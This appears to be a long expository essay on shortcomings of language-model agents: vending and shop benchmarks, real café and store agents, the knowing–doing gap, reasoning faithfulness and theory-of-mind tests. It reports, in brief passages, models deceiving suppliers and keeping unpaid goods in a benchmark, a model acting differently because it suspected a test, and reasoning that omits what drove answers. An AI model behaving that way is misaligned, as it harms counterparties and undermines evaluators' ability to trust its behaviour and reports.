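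The newer models no longer collapse as those of early 2025 did. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937. By August 2026, Opus 5 averaged $11,182. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515. That month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5, which earned less than Opus 5. A straight line through the successive record scores rises by $822 a month.

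Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, which is good evidence that they lose track of the business less often. But they also find better prices, and in the September test all three new models deceived suppliers and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A higher balance can therefore reflect better records, harder bargaining or worse conduct. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with several vending sites, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, so a final total reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Some newer tests trace gains and losses to single actions.

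Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came only twelfth, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that it was in a test and recalled the paper's formula for demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. Its suspicion was correct, and the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But a bulk discount raises the simulated balance whether or not the wholesaler is real, so the suspicion gave it no good reason to order so little. It is hard to know whether the suspicion caused the small orders.

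### What a person would earn

The first version included one human player, who had no prior knowledge of the task and played for five hours. The player covered 67 simulated days and finished with $844, less than Sonnet's average but more than Sonnet's worst run. Backlund and Petersson expected people's results to vary much less than models' results, mainly because this one player, after a single run, thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

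For the second version, the human figure is about $63,000 a year, or about $170 of profit a day, compared with about $41 a day for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the figure as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach. A person would still have to discover that strategy and carry it out for a year among dishonest suppliers, so the estimate does not support the paper's conclusion that even the best models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. It is more useful as a sign of how far scores in the simulation could still rise.

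### Napkins and gloves in Stockholm

Andon Labs also had agents run real businesses. In mid-April 2026 it opened a Stockholm café managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructed human baristas over Slack. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

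On some days Mona ordered too much bread for the café, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the limited context window. Once an old order has left it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". The bakery formula shows how this wastes money. When the record of an order drops out of the prompt, the next calculation treats the stock as missing, so the agent orders again and spends cash on surplus napkins that it could have spent on bread.

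This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every strange purchase. The six thousand napkins could also be one badly judged wholesale order. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. Mona made these two mistakes because it lacked knowledge of the kitchen and used poor judgement, so remembering past orders perfectly would not have prevented them. The software developer Willison (2026), who quotes these details from Andon Labs' account, adds that Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a mistaken order. The suppliers had to deal with these emails although they had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

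By May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of the budget was left. Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, while Andon Labs pointed to setup costs, and no published breakdown separates the two. Half a year later, low sales were also contributing to the losses. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. A café with so few customers would probably lose money even if its manager remembered everything it had bought.

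### An attendance policy in San Francisco

Luna, the agent that managed Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, had kept the information it needed but did not look for it. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It hired the staff, chose the stock and set the prices. After less than two weeks, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* already mentioned mistakes in the work schedule and large unnecessary orders.

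Luna also wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no action under the contract. In August 2026 Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff so that nobody's livelihood depends on an agent's judgement alone.

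The policy was in storage the whole time, but Luna failed to retrieve it, and looked for it only because somebody outside knew that it existed. Forgetting may not explain the entire delay, though. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning even after reviewing the records, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. A habit of leniency would have produced the same months of warnings. Leniency towards an employee may also be a defensible choice, so the clearer failure is that Luna did not apply, change or drop a policy it had written.

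### Ledgers, notes and reminders

A stock ledger is the simplest remedy for duplicate orders. Ordinary software can record what is on the shelf and what is on the way, and the harness can print both figures at the top of every prompt, so the agent does not have to remember the order or think to look it up. A ledger that showed "ordered, not yet received" each morning would also have contradicted the false belief behind most of the breakdowns of 2025. The ledger works because a program updates it from deliveries and sales. If the agent keeps the ledger itself, it may record guesses as facts, so it helps to record the source of each entry.

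Notes help less, because the agent has to go back and read them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of nearly every simulated day and never retrieved one, though writing them may have helped it think. The human player used the same scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which a buyer needs for every order. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a smaller context window, it did not use its storage tools noticeably more, even though it could keep less of its history in context.

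Repeating the facts also helps only partly. Laban and colleagues tested this on four of their tasks. GPT-4o scored 59 when the information came in pieces, 65 when the user repeated everything so far with each new piece, and 77 when a final message restated everything. It scored 91 when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The final message contained the same facts in the last two cases, so the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers, presumably accounts for the 14-point difference. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model collect everything they have told it and to take the result into a new conversation. A harness can do the same for an agent, provided it carries over what the user or supplier said and leaves out what the model assumed.

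Reminders work well for events with a known date. An agent that expects flour on Thursday can set a reminder to count the sacks that evening. But an attendance policy becomes relevant when someone is late, and no one knows in advance when that will be. A programmer could connect the policy to the time clock, so that the third late arrival adds the rule to the agent's prompt. The agent would no longer need to know when to check the policy, but the programmer would have to foresee which events call for which rule.

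Few people would have written a rule against buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison argues that a person should check any action by such agents that affects outsiders. That check would have caught the egg order before a supplier packed it. Paying someone to check also costs money, though, and in San Francisco people stepped in only after months of late arrivals. In Stockholm, Mona could have checked purchases more cheaply by asking the baristas on Slack before ordering, since they knew what the kitchen could cook.

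## Correct analysis followed by the wrong action

An agent can have everything it needs in its prompt, write down the right conclusion, and still not act on it. For example, an agent that buys flour for a bakery might write that it should try a new flour before settling on a supplier, and then order the usual flour again. Researchers call this the knowing–doing gap.

To measure it, they need a task in which a program can check the analysis and the action separately. Let K be the share of decisions in which the model states the right analysis, and KD the share in which it states the right analysis and also acts on it. Then

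gap = K − KD

conversion rate = KD / K

The conversion rate is needed as well because a model that is seldom right has a small gap whatever it does.

### The value of trying something new

Many measurements of the gap use bandit problems, named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Suppose that the bakery earns $5 on every batch made with its usual flour. A new flour would always earn either $2 or $8, with equal probability, and only a trial can reveal which. Over 50 batches the usual flour earns $250. If the baker tries the new flour once and then keeps the better one, the average total is

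5 + 49 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = $323.50

The trial batch earns no more than usual on average, but 49 later batches benefit from the result. Trying an option to learn about it is exploration, and using the best option known so far is exploitation. A player who only exploits is called greedy. Regret is how much less a player earns than they would have by always choosing the best option.

When payoffs vary from one try to the next, a single trial is not enough. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

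score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln(t) / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the player has chosen that option. After ten choices, an option that averaged 0.6 over eight tries scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36. One that averaged 0.5 over two tries scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02. UCB picks the second option despite its lower average, because two tries give little information about it.

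### Calculating the right button and pressing another

Early language models explored badly. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) found only one combination of model and prompt that reliably settled on the best option. It was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the right approach, summarised earlier results and told the model to reason step by step.

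In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason. Their prompt describes a room with coloured buttons and lists the model's earlier presses and rewards. When they wrote out their reasoning, Gemma2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried an average of only 6.5 of the ten buttons in 50 presses, and hardly any new ones after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, they tried about 2.5. The smallest model (2 billion parameters) also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards.

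To separate knowing from doing, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and then act on the scores. They counted the analysis as correct if the model's top-scoring button was the true one. The shares of all decisions were:

| Analysis | Pressed UCB's choice | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
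| Correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

K is therefore about 90% (the paper's text gives 87%), the gap is 69 percentage points and the conversion rate is 24%. UCB's choice can differ from the best button tried so far only while some button is still untried. So in most decisions the model calculated that it should press an untried button and then pressed one it had already tried. The gap is large partly because a run that never tries the last button repeats the same failure at every later step.

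When the harness made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button first, the model came close to UCB's results. It could use information well once it had collected it. Trying every option takes only ten trials with ten buttons, but a buyer with hundreds of possible suppliers would need hundreds.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning and actions that lead to high payoffs more likely. Regret fell in both models, and the 2-billion-parameter model's coverage of the ten buttons rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised coverage from 50% to 70%. The 2026 version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* found the same biases in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. According to its abstract, the training narrows the knowing–doing gap, but the main evidence concerns exploration and regret, and the 69-point gap was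 measured in a larger model.

*PaperGuide* (2026) gives more direct evidence by applying the same test to a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read scientific papers. The agent's analysis was correct in 16.5% of decisions, and it acted on that analysis in 8.3% of decisions, compared with 13.7% and 5.7% for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained agent therefore acted on 50% of its correct analyses, up from 42% for Qwen, but both models still failed to act on a correct analysis in about 8% of all decisions.

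Training can also make models greedy. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that models trained to imitate UCB became greedier than UCB and still outperformed it. Good average performance can therefore hide greedy behavior that fails when the best option turns up late. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) proposes training over many different tasks with several attempts at each, so that what the agent learns in one attempt helps it in the next.

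Newer models often explore well until the names of the options mislead them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options with fixed payoffs and measured regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was mostly unaffected by such names, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing task where the items' names suggested the wrong choice. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Warning the models about the names and also telling them to explore made them try more options. A buying agent may need both the warning and the instruction if a poor supplier has a name like Premium Flour.

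### Why a good predictor can be a poor agent

Language models are first trained to predict text, much of which records what people did. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect predictor can produce bad actions when a program carries out its predictions.

One reason is that the model may treat its own action as evidence about facts it has never observed. Take a stock trader with private information who buys before every rise and sells before every fall. The records show the trades and the profits but not the information. A model trained on them learns, correctly, that

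P(profit | the trader buys) = 1

When the model trades for itself, it has to guess. If rises and falls are equally likely, its purchases make a profit only half the time. It still predicts that each purchase is certain to make a profit, because in its training data a purchase was a sign that the price was about to rise. The bakery's agent could make the same mistake with an invoice. People usually check a delivery before paying the invoice, so if the agent pays without checking, it may carry on as if the flour had arrived.

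A predictor may also be too cautious, because it expects its own later moves to be poor. In a card game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds. Suppose that the model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who open with a diamond go on to win, so the shares of all games that are won are

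diamond first: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

heart first: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Only a third of the winners opened with a diamond, so a model asked to predict a winner's moves will open with one a third of the time. Every winner who opened with a diamond then played two more, so after that opening the model would do the same and be certain to win. Its forecast accurately describes the random players but not its own play.

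This might also explain some of the greedy choices models make in bandit problems. Trying the new flour was worthwhile only because the baker later used the result, so a model that predicts buyers will ignore the results of their own trials has no reason to run a trial. Douglas and colleagues did not test this idea.

Training on the model's own actions removes both errors because the data then record the results of those actions. Half of the model's purchases lose money, so its forecast probability of a profit falls to one half. It still lacks the trader's information but no longer acts as if it had it. In the card game, the model opens with a diamond in a third of its games and wins them all. It opens with a heart in the other two-thirds and wins half of those, so half of its wins open with a diamond. If the developers repeatedly retrain the model on only its wins, its odds of opening with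 a diamond double each round, and the share of games it opens that way rises from a third to half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths.

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit if the model starts with some chance of taking every action. A model that never presses the tenth button collects no data about it, which helps explain why a bonus for untried buttons worked. Their experiments used very small models. In a padlock game where only the experts knew part of the code, retraining cut a measure of false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 17%. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* uses a related procedure that repeatedly retrains language models on runs with low regret.

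### Does the written reasoning cause the choice?

A model's reasoning might be correct but have no effect on what the model does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. One way to detect the shortcut is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) transplanted reasoning between decisions made by gpt-oss-20b, which had to find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They took part of the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the map from another, where the model had made a different move. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60 to 67%, against 13 to 17% for the move it had originally made with that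 map. When they instead added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, its preference switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Neutral sentences rarely changed its preference.

The written reasoning can therefore steer the action, but much of it comes too late to do so. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. This fits the research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, which suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that a model may keep writing long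 after its answer is fixed.

A model's written reasoning can affect its choice and still omit what influenced that choice most. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Asking for fuller explanations may not help. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each step was necessary in a simple task, judging the tone of a text. It wrote more steps, but a measure of how much its answer depended on them rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

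Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. They asked about the wall in a separate call, so the reasoning behind the move may never have mentioned it. A correct answer to a direct question is weaker evidence of a knowing–doing gap than a correct calculation written just before the wrong action.

### How much of the gap remains in late 2026

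*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that models can analyze a situation correctly and still choose the wrong action. The study tested GPT-6.1 Sol and seventeen faster systems that choose from a list without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 88% of 19,663 situations from games, customer service and other agent tasks. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question about the situation correctly.

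That figure overstates the gap between analysis and action. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would follow correct answers even if the two were unrelated. It erred in 10.5% of the situations where it answered every question correctly and in 30% of the others. Many of the actions counted as errors were also as good as the listed answer, including 96% of those that followed correct analysis in one text game.

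Li and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test with four rules in order of priority and a record of events that determined which rule applied. The fast system JEV identified the four relevant facts almost perfectly and always chose correctly when given only a list of them, but it chose correctly only 79% of the time when given the record. When ordinary code applied the rules to JEV's answers about the facts, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar remedy, having an outside program run the algorithm when a model writes it correctly but executes it badly. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time when given the record. It got all four facts right but still chose wrongly in only 26 of 1,200 decisions.

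With explicit rules and a short record, a strong reasoning model has almost closed the gap between correct analysis and correct action. Reinforcement learning probably contributed, but GPT-6.1 differs from Gemma2 in many other ways, and the two models took different tests. Explicit rules are also rare in social settings. On customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 was right only 71% of the time. In 17% of the cases where the correct next step was an action, typically a change the customer had just confirmed, it sent another message instead. Some of that caution may be reasonable, although the test counts it as an error.

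Longer tasks still show a gap between analysis and action, though its size is harder to measure. In *CivBench* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT agents playing the strategy game Civilization VI had not carried out a substantial fraction of their stated plans ten turns later, though some of those plans may no longer have made sense. In the stock-keeping simulation of *STOCKTAKE* (2026), four models detected 84 to 88% of hidden problems but often ran out of stock in weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Those weeks had more shortages than the undiagnosed ones, which suggests that severe problems were both easier to spot and harder to fix. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks before the diagnosis.

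### Reasons given by simulated people

The explanations that simulated people give for their choices may not be what caused them. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared what models said with what they did in the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. The models' stated beliefs about how the people they role-played would behave did not consistently match how the models then acted in those roles, either for individuals or for whole populations. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which all ten agents in an all-GPT town discussed cooperation but earned too little to survive.

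Real people also fail to act on their intentions, so a model that says one thing and does another can still be a good stand-in for them. If simulated residents say they would leave a flooded district and then stay, a researcher needs data on what real residents said and did before treating this as a finding about people. The same applies when a simulated leader's actions in a nuclear crisis don't match its forecasts.

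*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes testing a model's stated reason by changing the factor presented as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a resident in a flood simulation leaves "because the neighbours left". The researcher can run the same scene a hundred times with the neighbours gone and a hundred times with them at home. If the resident leaves in 80 runs either way, the neighbours do not explain the departure. If the resident leaves in 80 runs with the neighbours gone but only 20 with them at home, the neighbours do influence the simulated resident, though only data from real floods can show whether neighbours influence people as much.

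## Working out what other people know and want

People act on what they believe, even when it is false. A supplier who has not heard that the bakery is nearly out of flour has no reason to raise the price, so an agent bargaining with the supplier needs to track what the supplier has heard. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and predict what they will do.

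### The false-belief test

The usual test of this ability is a story about someone who is wrong about a fact that the reader knows. In one version, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate. A reader who ignores Sam's point of view will answer "popcorn" both when asked what is in the bag and when asked what Sam believes is in it. Children develop this ability between the ages of four and six, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

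In an early test of language models, a program gave the model the story and an unfinished sentence, then recorded the probability of each possible next word. GPT-3.5 answered correctly in both of these cases. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after "She believes that the bag is full of", and "popcorn" 100% after a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside.

### High scores and small changes

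The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported these answers in early 2023 and concluded that the best models performed like nine-year-old children. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that researchers must either accept that the models have a theory of mind or doubt the tests they had long used on children.

Ullman (2023) rejected that choice in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe the bag held chocolate, then retested GPT-3.5 on the new version.

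| Change to the story | Probability that Sam believes "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat, thought it was in the basket. It may have learned from many published copies of the test that people in such stories are wrong about where things are.

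Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine can answer 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply. But GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details that have nothing to do with beliefs. When the bag was transparent and the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loved eating, it preferred "popcorn", but an accidental double space in the prompt reversed that preference. The answer to a single wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can or cannot reason about beliefs.

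In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They also found that people did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, though not as badly as the models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, concede that such stories can test more than theory of mind. A reader has to know what "transparent" implies, and the wording can mislead. If a story points out that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentions it and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label.

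Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story of the transparent bag in small steps to find where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This suggests that their errors came more from a lack of common sense about seeing than from a failure to understand belief. An agent with either weakness would make the same wrong prediction, but telling it that Sam can see the popcorn would help only if it lacked common sense about seeing.

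Later successes on the same stories prove little, because the stories may have entered the training data. Hu and colleagues add that a developer can raise a model's score without changing how it reasons by training it on the items it failed.

### Reciting a familiar answer

GPT-3.5's answer about Mark is recitation, which means repeating a familiar pattern from the training text when the case calls for a different answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) looked for recitation in 11 tasks outside psychology by changing a rule in each task but keeping the general method of solving it.

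One task was adding two-digit numbers. In base 10, 27 + 15 = 42. In base 9, a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 gives 3 with 1 carried, and the sum is 43. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the new rule, since 90% of the time it could name the next number in base 9. In a chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, and GPT-4 had to judge whether an opening was legal. It always gave the new starting positions correctly, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, when guessing would give 50%.

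Familiarity seems to explain much of the difference. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. But it could also reason to some extent, since its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% with sixteen worked examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time. They acknowledge that some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, as when a musician has to recall a melody and then move it to another key.

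Models trained to reason still recited memorized solutions in 2025. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to school problems often cut the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high by more than 60%. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of eleven models solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured thinking narrowed the gap but did not close it.

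### False beliefs and newer models

Newer models do much better on altered false-belief stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that no model could have seen them in training. Reasoning models handled the changes more reliably than other models. The researchers think these models find the right answer more consistently, and doubt that they have acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

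An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what one knows. In the experiment, a character believes that an object is in a blue container, but it is now in a red one. GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100% that the character would look in the blue container, whether or not the prompt revealed where the object was. GPT-4o gave an average of 43% when the prompt did not reveal the location and about 77% when it did. Adults often show some curse of knowledge, so GPT-5 may give good advice on such problems but be inaccurate when used to simulate people.

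Models are worse at bringing about a belief than at recognising one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that lead someone else to a particular belief. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in slightly under half, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in roughly a third. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than GPT-5 (96 against 89) on the false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), which asks models to state what the characters believe.

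### Knowing what Mary knows

A model may recognise what someone believes and still fail to use this when it predicts what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
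- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The table shows the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
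| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores of 10 to 25% are far worse than guessing. These models usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, although they had just answered that she did not. GPT-5, added in a later version of the study, did worse on both harder questions than o1-preview, a model about a year older.

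In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote that safety would be the neighbour's main concern and gave the same wrong answer. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

The wording may explain some of these errors. A story that opens with mouldy chips leads readers to expect the mould to matter. But when people answered the same questions about 50 of the stories, their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next. The researchers also reworded the question about what was reasonable, and the three models they tested still scored below 30%.

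Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knew raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on what she would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether that was reasonable. With the same reminder, GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on predicting her action but only to 42.2% on judging it. When the prompt also told the models to think carefully about what each person was aware of, all three models in this test averaged at least 94% over the three questions. So they could make the right inference but often didn't unless prompted. This resembles the knowing–doing gap, except that the model fails to use its analysis when predicting or judging someone else's action rather than when choosing its own.

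*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in small open models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the characters knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the latter figure to 63.2%, and a worked example raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy at judging what was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, another set of stories, it was at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a test of beliefs that change over time, Qwen 2.5 7B was better at applying beliefs than at recognising them. *DialToM* (2026) cites another benchmark, RecToM, with a gap like SimpleToM's.

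A harness can use such reminders too. Before the bakery's agent predicts a supplier's reply, the harness can query the model about what the supplier knows and add the answer to the next prompt. This is easier in SimpleToM, where the researchers know which fact matters, than in a negotiation where dozens of facts might matter.

### One author for all the characters

Researchers can simulate a conversation by giving a single model every character's goals and secrets and having it write all the dialogue, so that it doesn't have to guess what any character knows. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with using a separate agent to play each character.

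The study used 90 social situations and 40 characters. In one situation, a person is selling an antique chair for $100, and the buyer's private goal is to get it for $80. Each model produced 450 conversations in each set-up, and GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Set-up | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
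| Separate agents that see each other's goals and secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writing the whole conversation | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Some of the difference comes from information the characters should not have. In one task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Donovan and Benjamin know five people each, and only Jacob is on both lists. In one conversation written by a single model, Donovan mentions Jacob first. A real guest who picked a name at random would be right one time in five. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through conversations written by a single model, compared with 39% for separate agents.

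In simulated bargaining, conversations written by one model ended in a sale 94% of the time, against 30% for separate agents. Shared information does not explain this gap, because agents that could see each other's goals still scored significantly lower than the single model. A model that writes both sides seems to steer them towards agreement. This makes the simulated bargainers look more skilful than they are, because a seller who gives in at once also makes a sale. Separate agents may sometimes have been right to walk away, since no deal makes sense when the buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest.

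Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on 1,252 conversations that a single model had written. When the fine-tuned model played one character with private information, its score rose from 6.95 to 7.93. Human judges no longer found its conversations significantly less natural than those written by a single model. It now made a sale 93% of the time, probably because it had learned to be agreeable more than to bargain.

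The fine-tuned model barely improved at finding a shared friend. In one conversation, the model, playing Donovan, asked straight away about Chris and then about Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knew. It had learned from its training conversations to name a friend early, but their writer had known which friend to name. The model trained on the stock trader's records makes the same mistake.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, and newer ones may handle private information better. But a stronger model that writes both sides of a conversation would still have access to both characters' private information. It is also easy to overlook that a simulation works this way. The first version of Smallville's code generated the residents' conversations similarly, which Zhou and colleagues found out only by reading the code. They recommend that every study of simulated people report what each character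 can see.

### A deadline that the seller did not know about

Suppose that the bakery's oven breaks and its agent tries to buy a used one. The seller would accept $600. An ordinary buyer could get a similar oven next week and would pay at most $800. The bakery has a large order to bake by Friday and would pay up to $1,200, but the seller does not know this. To keep the example simple, assume that the two sides settle halfway between the seller's lowest price and the most that the seller thinks the buyer would pay:

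price = (seller's lowest price + buyer's highest price, as the seller sees it) / 2

If the seller thinks the bakery is an ordinary buyer, the price is (600 + 800) / 2 = $700. If the seller knows about Friday, it is (600 + 1,200) / 2 = $900.

The deadline is in the agent's prompt, and the agent wrongly assumes the seller knows it. It therefore expects to pay $900 and sees no point in a low offer. It opens with $850 and writes that it hopes to settle quickly because of Friday. The seller would have settled for $700, but now realises the buyer is in a hurry and asks for $950. They agree on $900, so the mistake costs the bakery $200.

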